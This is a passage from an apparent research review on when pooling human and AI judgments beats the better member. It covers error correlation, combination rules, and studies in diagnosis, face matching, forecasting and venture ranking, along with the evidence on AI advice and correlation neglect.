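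They also tried prompts intended to make the models' errors differ from people's. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative, and its prompt asked for an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. The table shows some of the results. Human forecasts alone, after a linear correction, had a mean squared error of 0.154 on ForecastBench and 0.00524 on the survey experiments.

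| Task | Prompt | Error correlation | AI's squared error | Squared error of the cautious combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench | Correct for human error | 0.995 | 0.506 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench | Unreasonable prediction | 0.498 | 0.216 | 0.153 |
| Survey experiments | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments | Correct for human error | 0.175 | 0.0230 | 0.00520 |
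| Survey experiments | Unreasonable prediction | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00490 |

In the survey experiments, the unreasonable predictions were less accurate than the ordinary ones but more useful when combined with the human forecasts. They reduced the error of those forecasts by 6%, while the ordinary predictions reduced it by 3% despite the positive correlation. On ForecastBench, combining the forecasts reduced the error very little. But the cautious rule gives the AI no weight unless an improvement is guaranteed, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5's predictions contained no useful information.

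The human experts' error on ForecastBench is also oddly high. Before the linear correction, their mean squared error was 0.514, while answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. The scale doesn't explain this, since the prompts specified forecasts between 0 and 1. Asking GPT-5 for unreasonable predictions cut its error by more than half, which is also strange. Both results would make sense if the analysis had reversed the outcomes, with 1 standing for events that didn't happen, but the paper doesn't confirm this. A reversal would inflate the correlation too, but it wouldn't change the gaps between the human and AI forecasts, which are small enough that the correlation would probably still be close to 0.9 after the outcomes were fixed.

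Even a correct figure would overstate how much the forecasters have in common because, like Spiro's correlations between AI models' forecasts, it includes the effect of unpredictable outcomes. Suppose two forecasters are calibrated and their information is independent once the outcome is fixed. The correlation between their errors is then

√(B₁ × B₂) / v

where B₁ and B₂ are their mean squared errors and v is the variance of the outcome, which is at most 0.25 for yes-or-no events. If both had an error of 0.154, the correlation would be at least 0.62, although neither shares any information or mistakes with the other.

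The condition for a guarantee avoids this problem because it uses the covariance between human and AI forecasts with the true outcome held fixed. The reported correlations appear to use the difference between forecast and outcome, so the 0.963 doesn't show how far GPT-5 is from meeting the condition. A better test would measure the correlation between human and AI forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

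### A disputed limit on error correlation

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim that there is a sharp cut-off. Above a certain error correlation, they argue, no rule that uses the members' answers and confidence ratings can beat the better member. For two members with the same accuracy a, their formula puts the cut-off at

a² / (1 − a)

At 80% accuracy the formula gives 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The paper's text gives 0.8 for the same case, and a footnote limits the formula to members whose accuracy is close to chance. The formula gives values above 1 once accuracy passes about 62%, so it does not rule out any correlation for most members worth pooling.

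The impossibility claim also conflicts with their own model, in which each member's confidence comes from a normally distributed signal. As in Steyvers and colleagues' model, two equally good signals are stronger together than either alone at any correlation below 1. For example, two members who are each right 80% of the time, and whose signals have a correlation of 0.9, can be right 80.6% of the time together.

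In their data, pairs below the claimed cut-off gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over the better member, and pairs above it gained an average of 0.3. This fits the usual finding that pooling helps less as errors become more alike, and explaining it doesn't require a threshold.

### What resolved cases make possible

Once outcomes are available, a firm can test a pooled rule instead of relying on assumptions. Suppose the rule and the model give different answers in 100 of 1,000 cases with known outcomes, and the rule is right in 60 of those 100. The rule is 2 percentage points more accurate than the model, with a standard error of 1 point. With 250 cases and the same proportions, the standard error would be 2 points, and the firm couldn't distinguish the gain from luck.

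*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a theorem based on this kind of counting. It assumes that when the person and the AI agree, the final decision always matches their answer. The combination then beats both of them if and only if it is right more often than wrong when it sides with the person against the AI, and also when it sides with the AI against the person. The theorem is correct, but its conditions essentially restate its conclusion, since the first is equivalent to beating the AI and the second to beating the person. A firm can use it to decide what to count once the outcomes are known, but not to choose a rule before then.

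They apply the theorem to seven clinical datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. This is AI advice rather than pooling, but the counting works the same way. In a study of knee scans, clinicians kept their own answer over the AI's 440 times and were right 202 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, below the AI's 80%. In a study of colorectal lesions, they were right in 954 of 1,205 such cases, and their final accuracy was 80%, above both their initial 77% and the AI's 73%. The final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians' initial diagnoses and the AI's answers in three of the seven datasets.

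The number of resolved cases needed to learn a rule depends on the size of the ensemble. Lin and Chen calculate how many it takes to bring a learned rule's mean squared error within ε of the best possible rule's. If each of n members can receive m different signals, and those signals may be related in any way, the number of cases needed is at least proportional to

m^(n − 2) / ε

apart from logarithmic factors. With ten possible signals per member, this minimum is 1,000 times larger for five members than for two. If the signals are independent once the outcome is fixed, a number proportional to 1/ε² is enough, however many members there are. A firm pooling one person with one model therefore has a much easier learning problem than one pooling a large panel, unless it can justify assuming independence.

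Some guarantees hold even if the AI is poor. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, have a person list the plausible answers to a case, such as three possible diagnoses. The AI can then remove answers from the list or add others. Their method sets the limits on these changes from resolved cases:

1. For each past case, give the correct answer a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the AI assigned to it.
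2. Separate the cases in which the person's list contained the correct answer from those in which it didn't.
3. Among cases where the list contained it, find the score that only 5% of correct answers exceed. In new cases, remove a listed answer only if its score is higher than this.
4. Among cases where the list missed it, find the score that 30% of correct answers exceed. In new cases, add every unlisted answer whose score is no higher than this.

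In a new case, the AI has at most a 5% chance of removing the correct answer if the person's list contains it, and at least a 70% chance of adding it if the list doesn't. These guarantees hold even if the AI is inaccurate, but the lists become longer and therefore less useful. Stricter guarantees require more data. Limiting wrongful removals to 1% takes at least 99 past cases in which the person's list contained the correct answer, and with fewer the method removes nothing. The percentages are averages over all cases, so they may not hold for every type of patient. A clinic that needs one diagnosis still has to choose from the list.

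These guarantees require new cases to be like the old ones, and Byun and Wilder show that a learned rule can transfer badly. They fitted weights for human and AI forecasts on every topic but one, then tested them on the remaining topic. For survey experiments about immigration attitudes, the mean squared error was about six times as large as with weights fitted on that topic, but for experiments about framing the two errors were almost the same. People may also change how they answer as they learn where the AI is strong.

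To deal with such changes, Noorani and colleagues offer a second version of their method that adjusts the limits after every case. If the AI has just removed a correct answer, the method makes removal harder, so more answers stay on the list. If the AI has kept a correct answer, the method makes removal slightly easier. This version makes no assumption about how the cases change, but it needs the correct answer after each one. A clinic may get that from a biopsy within days, but a firm may wait years to learn how a recruit turns out, and it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

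## Experiments that pooled independent human and AI judgments

Researchers usually test human–AI ensembles after the fact. They collect separate answers to the same cases from people and AI models, then calculate what a rule for combining those answers would have decided. Researchers can easily try many combinations this way, but nobody acts on the pooled answers. In these tests, pooling beat the best member in medical diagnosis and face identification, gave mixed results in forecasting, and failed in a tournament that ranked new business ventures.

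### Diagnosing written cases

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) pooled 40,762 sets of physicians' diagnoses with the answers of five language models. The 2,133 cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and trainees work through written descriptions of patients' symptoms, records and test results. More than half of the physicians were residents, still in training. The models were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B, all released in 2023 or early 2024. Physicians could give one diagnosis or a ranked list, and each model ranked its five most probable diagnoses.

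A rule can't add up support for a diagnosis until it recognises that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" are the same answer. The researchers therefore matched every answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary with more than 360,000 concepts:

1. Standardise the text by removing filler words, converting plurals and British spellings, and identifying acronyms.
2. Look for an entry, or one of its listed synonyms, that contains exactly the same words. This worked for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'.
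3. For the rest, use a language model trained on medical text to find the entry closest in meaning.

As a check, the researchers applied the third step to diagnoses that the second had already matched, and the two steps agreed 99.4% of the time. But those diagnoses were easy to match, so the third step probably makes more mistakes on answers whose wording matches no entry.

The rule then gives each diagnosis points. A member's first choice earns that member's full weight, the second choice half of it, the third choice a third of it, and so on. The diagnosis with the most points goes to the top of the collective list. In this invented example, the model has a weight of 1.5 and the physician a weight of 1.

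| Diagnosis | Model's rank | Points from model | Physician's rank | Points from physician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Pneumonia | 1 | 1.50 | – | 0 | 1.50 |
| Pericarditis | 3 | 0.50 | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| Heart attack | – | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model has more weight, but the physician's first choice wins because the model ranked it second. Ranked lists contain enough information for a pair to outperform its better member, whereas two single votes do not.

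The researchers set the weights using one-fifth of the cases and tested the rule on the other four-fifths, repeating this with different splits. Every member starts with a weight of 1. When success is measured as right or wrong, a member who gets a training case right gains weight equal to the share of the group that got it wrong. In a group of three, the only member to get a case right gains two-thirds, and nobody gains anything if all three are right. Each model had its own weight, but all the physicians shared one, because many had diagnosed only a few cases. Pools with equal weights usually did less well but still generally beat individual physicians and models.

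One physician pooled with one model was more accurate than either alone, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. Adding a physician helped the least accurate model most and the most accurate model least.

Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to physicians and models making different errors. Individual physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models in 34% to 54%, depending on the model. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, a physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. Two language models also agreed on a wrong first choice more often than a physician and a model did. With tens of thousands of possible disorders, wrong answers tend to be scattered across many entries, while the points for correct answers add up under the same entry.

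The errors were still far from independent. The percentages imply that a physician and the most accurate model both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their errors had been unrelated, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.3. Even a pool that listed every diagnosis either of them suggested would therefore have missed the correct one in about 24% of cases, compared with 34% for the model alone.

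Part of the gain may also come from how the study measured success. One measure counted a list as correct if the right diagnosis was in the top five. For a physician paired with the most accurate model, the miss rates imply weights in a ratio of about 2.4 to 1 in the model's favour. The model's five choices would then score 2.4, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.48 points, and the physician's first choice would score 1. If that choice is not already on the model's list, it enters in third place and pushes out only the model's fifth choice. A hospital that has to act on a single diagnosis gives up more when it replaces the model's first choice with the physician's. But adding a physician also improved the accuracy of the top-ranked diagnosis.

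Groups of physicians were stronger partners than individual physicians. Five physicians together missed the correct diagnosis in 22% of cases, a lower rate than any of the models had. When the group missed it, a model listed it only 17% to 32% of the time.

The gains would probably be smaller in a real clinic. The platform's editors may have preferred instructive cases and left out both very rare and very ordinary ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard their improvements as a likely upper bound. Adding a physician's judgment would probably also help newer models less, since the best of these five models gained the least.

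Abels and Lenaerts (2025) reached a similar conclusion with groups of 2 to 16 members, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Mixed groups beat both all-human and all-AI ones. The language models were individually more accurate, while the people's answers were more varied.

### Matching faces

Pooling also succeeded in an earlier study of face identification. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues asked 57 forensic facial examiners to rate how sure they were that each of 20 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. Four algorithms gave each pair a similarity score. The researchers converted those scores to the examiners' scale and averaged one examiner's rating with one algorithm's score.

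The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a random pair showing two different people. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The median examiner scored 0.93 and the best algorithm 0.96. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the algorithm's gave a median of 1.0, better than either alone and better than averaging two examiners' ratings.

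The test was too small to show how large the advantage is. It had 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs, so only 96 comparisons between the two kinds were possible. The algorithm's score of 0.96 means it got about four of those in the wrong order, so averaging could correct only those few mistakes.

The examiners and the best algorithm were also unusually close in accuracy, but algorithms kept improving. The four algorithms scored 0.68 (from 2015), 0.76 (from 2016), and 0.85 and 0.96 (both from 2017), so the examiners were much more accurate than the 2015 algorithm but slightly less accurate than the best one from 2017. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2018 that the best algorithms failed in 0.2% of searches of a large photograph database, down from 4% in 2014. Database searches are a different task from judging hard pairs, but a wider accuracy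 gap means that an examiner's errors must overlap less with the algorithm's for equal weighting to help. Choosing better examiners may not solve this problem, because Dobolyi and others found that the best human recognisers tended to agree most with the algorithms.

### Combining AI forecasts with a human crowd

In forecasting, the human forecast combined with the AI's often comes from a crowd. It may be the average of a group's forecasts or the price in a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. A model that improves one person's forecast when the two are combined may not improve a crowd's, because the crowd has already averaged out many individual mistakes.

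Early results were encouraging. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) compared 12 language models with 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions from a three-month forecasting tournament. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the models' combined forecasts and the people's, though with only 31 questions they could have detected only a large one. In a second study, they showed two of the models the median human forecast and let them revise their own. The revised forecasts were 17% to 28% more accurate, but a plain average of the human and AI forecasts was more accurate still. Also in 2024, Halawi and colleagues found that a weighted average of their AI system's forecasts (20%) and the human crowd's (80%) was more accurate than either alone.

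*ForecastGym* (2026), a newer test, did not reproduce that gain. It blended the average forecast of four language models with a market price, giving the models 50% of the weight in one blend and 20% in another. The scores below are Brier scores, the mean squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier score on each question's last state |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.217 |
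| Average of four models | 0.219 |
| 50% models, 50% market | 0.189 |
| 20% models, 80% market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

Blending the market's and the models' forecasts gave much better results than the models alone, but no improvement over the market alone. A different weight would not have changed this. Putting the scores into the formula for a weighted average gives an average product of the two sides' errors of about 0.180. This is larger than the market's squared error of 0.176, so even a small positive weight on the models makes the blend slightly worse than the market. The correlation between the two sides' errors was about 0.92, and the models would have helped only if it had been below about 0.90.

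*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a more favourable result with a specialised system that searches for news, makes several forecasts and combines them. The system was less accurate than the market consensus, but pooling its forecasts with the consensus was more accurate than the consensus alone. The two results may differ because of the quality of the AI forecasts or the choice of markets.

Tests on questions that have already been settled can also overstate an AI's accuracy, because an online search may turn up the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus, notes that such leaks affected 1.65% of search results in one evaluation of the AIA system. If a leak gives the AI information that the market lacked at the time, the test will exaggerate how much the AI adds to the market.

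*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) tested markets in which people and AI agents traded together to predict whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Mixed markets had the lowest error in sociology and political science, all-human markets did best in psychology, and all-AI markets were slightly ahead in marketing. Traders can see and respond to the price, so these markets don't pool independent judgments. The differences could also be due to chance, since in one field the AI market beat the mixed market by three correct predictions to two.

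### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Metaculus compares a team of ten leading bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters ("Pros") on the same questions, and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −1 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the Pros did.

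The bot team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. It scored −0.26 in the summer 2026 tournament (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. The best individual people still beat the best individual bots in the summer, with Pros taking the top four places.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports similar results for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them. The comparison uses human forecasts from 2024 and adjusts statistically for the different questions that newer systems have answered. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this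 compares AI with an old snapshot of human forecasting. The Metaculus results don't have that weakness, because people and bots answered the same questions during the same months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI systems now match or beat top people on traditional forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised ones.

AI systems that match individual experts may still depend on human crowds. On many ForecastBench questions, the systems receive the current market price, so their forecasts may already include the crowd's judgment. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. A system could therefore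 rank highly on these questions by copying the price, and adjusting the price would usually make its forecast worse.

A human crowd therefore still adds accuracy to most AI forecasts, at least when the crowd is a well-functioning market. Whether the AI adds anything to the crowd is less certain. (Market prices are also becoming less purely human, since traders can consult AI systems before they bet.)

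The Pros and the Metaculus bots are better candidates for pooling because they are almost equally accurate. Averaging two equally accurate sets of forecasts lowers the Brier score more when the forecasts differ more, but the reduction is only 0.0025 if they typically differ by 10 percentage points and 0.01 if they differ by 20.

### Ranking new ventures

In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) found no benefit from pooling people's predictions with those of the best AI model. They asked people and 19 language models to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The people and models all judged the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words while fundraising was still under way, so no model could have learned the results in training.

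Each model made 870 comparisons, pairing every project with every other in both orders. A group of 346 managers shared the same comparisons, with each person making three. Three investors with MBA training instead ranked all 30 projects. The researchers pooled two rankings by putting their underlying scores on a common scale and averaging them. Three other pooling rules gave similar results. The table shows how closely each ranking matched the final order of money raised, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

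| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and best investor | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |

Gemini put 79% of project pairs in the right order, and the best investor put 67% in the right order. No pairing of a person with a model beat Gemini alone. The only pair that beat it was Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, and the advantage of 0.03 was not statistically significant.

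The accuracy gap explains most of this. If x is the correlation between two members' rankings, and their own correlations with the outcome are 0.74 and 0.45, an equally weighted average has a correlation with the outcome of roughly

(0.74 + 0.45) / √(2(1 + x))

The observed result of 0.67 implies that x is about 0.58, at the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues report for investors and leading models. For the average to beat Gemini, x would have had to be below about 0.29. Equal weighting failed because the investor was much less accurate than Gemini and agreed with it too often.

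Even the best weighting of the investor's and Gemini's rankings would have had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome, the same as Gemini alone to two decimal places. The investor seems to have had almost no useful information that Gemini lacked. The investor's ranking had a correlation of 0.45 with the outcome, and copying Gemini's ranking with random mistakes would have given 0.58 × 0.74 = 0.43.

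Choudhary and colleagues' account of private information would predict this result. The investors could not meet the founders, try the products or ask questions. They had only the written summaries, which the models could also read, so the task resembled dynamic pricing more than recruitment. The experiment doesn't show whether an investor who had interviewed the founders would have improved on Gemini.

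Thirty ventures are also too few to rule out a modest benefit. The standard error of the investor's correlation is about 0.15. If the true correlation were 0.60 and everything else stayed the same, the best mix would score 0.77. That gain would be useful to an investor choosing among hundreds of projects, but the result for Gemini and GPT-5 Mini shows that a gain of 0.03 is too small to detect with 30 ventures.

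The comparison was also demanding because the researchers identified the best model after they knew the results. The 19 models had an average correlation of 0.51, and a firm choosing one in advance might not have picked Gemini. The models' rankings on a second set of 26 projects correlated only moderately with their rankings on the first, at about 0.54, so past performance helps in choosing a model but does not guarantee picking the best one.

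Rank correlation also treats all the projects alike, while an investor mostly cares about finding the few big successes. The managers' combined ranking was poor overall, but its top five projects raised 85% as much money as the five most successful ones. The best investor's top five raised 50% as much. A person or crowd that adds nothing to the full ranking might still help find the winners, but the tests of pooled rankings did not measure this.

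Wang (2025) concludes in *Optimizing Business Forecasting through Human-AI Decision Fusion*, a short theoretical paper, that an ensemble can improve accuracy if at least one member does better than chance and there is a systematic way to identify when the members' errors complement each other. This is weaker than Choudhary and colleagues' condition that every member must do better than chance, and it fits the earlier example of the doctor who was no better than a coin toss but still useful. Wang tested a rule that learns from each round of forecasts, but only in simulation, so the results don't show how well it would work with real managers.

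### Accuracy gaps, shared errors and results

The results fit the mathematics of averaging fairly well. Pooling helped when the human and the AI were close in accuracy or made clearly different errors. It failed when one was much less accurate and shared most of the other's errors. The table includes Byun and Wilder's survey-experiment forecasts, in which the AI was much less accurate than people but made different errors.

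| Task | AI alone | People alone | Error correlation | Pool compared with its best member | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face pairs (Phillips and colleagues) | AUC 0.96 | AUC 0.93 | – | Better: AUC 1.0 | 2017 |
| Written medical cases (Zöller and colleagues) | 66% listed correctly by the best model | 51% listed correctly by one physician | About 0.3 | Better | 2023–2024 |
| Survey experiments (Byun and Wilder) | Squared error 0.0285 | Squared error 0.0052 | 0.22 | Slightly better: error 3% lower | 2025 |
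| World events (*ForecastGym*) | Brier score 0.219 | Brier score 0.176 (market) | About 0.92 | Slightly worse: 0.179 with 20% on the models | Tested in 2026 |
| New ventures (Csaszar and colleagues) | Rank correlation 0.74 | Rank correlation 0.45 | About 0.74 | Worse: 0.67 | 2025 |

The error correlations for the medical cases, world events and ventures are calculated from the published results. The figure for ventures treats the rankings as numerical forecasts. The correlations aren't strictly comparable, because those between the errors of probability forecasts also reflect unpredictable events.

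Most of the positive results with language models come from 2023 and 2024 models. These include the five in the medical study, those in the early forecasting studies and the Llama 2 models whose judgments Yáñez and colleagues combined with those of neuroscientists. The image networks used by Steyvers and colleagues are even older. In newer tests, the AIA system improved on a market consensus and GPT-5-mini slightly improved people's forecasts of survey experiments, but the people in the venture tournament did not improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than all of these, so a firm would need to repeat the comparison with one of the new models and its own cases to find out whether its staff would improve on that model.

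## Pooling compared with giving people AI advice

Most people who use AI in a decision see its answer and then decide for themselves. Whether this works better than pooling the two answers with a formula depends on how well people weigh the AI's answer against their own.

### Why the order matters

Suppose a manager would forecast sales of 120 and a model forecasts 100. If the manager writes down 120 before seeing the model's forecast, the firm can average the two and get 110. If the manager sees the model's forecast first and then answers 108, the manager has already combined it with their own judgment, and nobody can tell what they would have said alone. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe this kind of combination as a cognitive process inside the person instead of a statistical one.

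The two judgments are also no longer made independently. In the earlier example, the model's typical error was 10, the manager's was 12 and their errors had a correlation of 0.3. If the manager sees the model's forecast and always moves halfway towards it, the correlation between the manager's final errors and the model's rises to 0.77. The manager's final forecasts are then the midpoints of the two original forecasts, so their typical error is 8.9. Averaging them with the model's forecasts a second time would leave the typical error at 8.9.

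Advice therefore matches pooling if the person applies a sensible weight consistently. If the manager's weight on the model instead averages 50% but varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to who is right, the typical error rises to 9.7. That removes most of the improvement over the model's own error of 10. But a manager who gives the model more weight when it is more accurate could beat any fixed formula. The choice between advice and pooling depends largely on whether people can do this.

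Forecasting researchers have long doubted that people use such advice well. Harvey (2005), in *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, advised people to average their forecast with the statistical one instead of combining the two by judgment. If they insisted on using judgment, he recommended that they adjust the statistical forecast rather than revise their own. *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) notes earlier findings that forecasters made unnecessary changes to reliable statistical forecasts and ignored forecasts that would have been an ideal starting point. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes work by Balakrishnan and others in which people blended their own judgment with an algorithm's. They relied on the algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it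 was less valuable. Schoenegger and colleagues found that language models have the same difficulty with human advice, since a plain average of the human and model forecasts was more accurate than the models' revised forecasts.

The weight people give to advice is hard to measure. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and forecast again. In the pooled estimates, participants gave the recommendation a weight of 0.65 when it came from an "enterprise" AI system and 0.55 when it came from a human expert. When the researchers instead averaged each participant's weights and left out cases where the advice was close to the participant's first forecast, the order reversed, with 0.38 for the AI system and 0.44 for the human expert.

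Steyvers and Kumar distinguish four ways to time the AI's answer: showing it with the problem, after the person has answered, on request, or after a delay. Experiments have had mixed results on whether answering first makes the person's final decision more accurate. But it gives the firm an independent human answer, so the firm can later calculate what decision pooling would have produced and compare it with the final one.

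In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found that people who received AI advice became more accurate individually, but their answers converged, so they lost some of the knowledge that the AI lacked. A firm would therefore benefit less from pooling several people's answers if they had all seen the same recommendation. Fügener and colleagues suggest personalising the advice to limit the convergence.

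### The evidence on working with AI

Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments is the best-known evidence on how well people do with AI input. It covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 370 results use different measures, so Vaccaro and colleagues convert them to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. A positive value means the combination did better than whatever it is compared with.

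| Experiments | Compared with | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | Better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better than AI | Better of the two | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | Better of the two | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing among options | Better of the two | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | Better of the two | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

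People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the stronger of the two alone. The combination did better than the stronger one alone when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

Stubbornness would produce much the same pattern. Suppose one party has a typical error of 10 and the other 15, their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and the person, who has no idea when the AI is right, always gives its answer a weight of 30%. If the person is the better party, this weighting lowers the typical error from the person's 10 to 9.4. If the AI is better, it raises the typical error from the AI's 10 to 11.8. A plain average would have a typical error of 10.2 in both cases, so when the AI is better, it would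 add much less error than the stubborn person does.

People made the final decision in nearly all of the systems reviewed, so the average of −0.23 reflects how well they combined the answers and is not evidence against statistical pooling. A formula given the same people's independent answers might have done better or worse.

The same is true of the newer evidence. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find and read new experiments involving generative AI and update the averages. As of October 2026, it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, and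 the human checks were small. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

### Explanations need feedback

Participants in these experiments rarely had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined how the experiments in the 2024 review's 74 papers were designed. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

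Feedback mattered most when the AI also explained its answers:

| AI explanations | Feedback on outcomes | Results | Average *g* against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Yes | Yes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

An explanation may make an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right, and people can learn which explanations to believe only if they find out whether the answers were right. This would explain the results in the table, but the evidence is weak. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero and is based on 24 results. No experiment varied only the feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have had easier tasks or more suitable AI models. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

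A separate experiment also suggests that convincing people is the wrong aim. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. About the same share beat it when they also saw a neutral explanation, and fewer did when the explanation was written to be persuasive. (Some of the 24 were probably lucky, since a person exactly as skilled as the AI would often beat it over a limited number of cases.)

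If feedback is the remedy, it will help least where outcomes take years to appear, as in hiring. Berger and colleagues also write that statistically combining independent judgments is a well-documented way to outperform both the person and the AI. That claim is too strong, because no pairing of a person with Gemini beat Gemini alone in the venture tournament.

### Counting the same evidence twice

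People who take advice can also go wrong by forgetting that the adviser has seen the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a physician who doesn't realise that an AI recommendation already accounts for a test result, and so counts the result twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. It leaves the physician giving too little weight to other observations, such as how the patient looks.

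Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model the problem for yes-or-no decisions. The person and the AI each hold a number of equally informative facts, and some of the facts are the same. Someone who neglects the overlap adds up the two sides' evidence as if every fact were new. If the person has *h* facts, the AI has *a* and they share *s*, the person ends up as accurate as someone with

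(h + a)² / (h + a + 2s)

facts who uses them perfectly. In the table, the person has 100 facts and already knows 90% of what the AI knows.

| Facts the AI has | Shared facts | Person who double-counts | AI alone | Person who allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 94.5 | 10 | 101 |
| 20 | 18 | 92.3 | 20 | 102 |
| 50 | 45 | 93.8 | 50 | 105 |
| 80 | 72 | 100 | 80 | 108 |
| 100 | 90 | 105.3 | 100 | 110 |
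| 110 | 99 | 108.1 | 110 | 111 |

Without the AI, the person would score 100. A weak AI makes the person less accurate, and doubling its knowledge from 10 facts to 20 lowers accuracy further, because the person already knows most of the added facts and counts them twice. The AI starts to help when it knows more than 80 facts. By 110, it is more accurate than the person it advises, so the firm would do better to use the AI alone. A person who allowed for the overlap would gain from the AI in every row.

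Double-counting lowers accuracy slightly. A person who is right 80% of the time with 100 facts would be right 79.1% of the time with 92.3. Even if the AI knew nothing that the person didn't, double-counting would lower accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points for someone who gave the AI's evidence full weight.

Trusting the AI less gives a person some protection against a weak AI. If the person multiplies the AI's evidence by β before adding it, a weak AI can do harm only when the fraction of its facts that it shares with the person is above 1 − β/2. This limit is 50% at full weight and 75% at half weight. But a person who gives a strong AI less weight also wastes some of its good advice, so the best level of trust depends on the AI.

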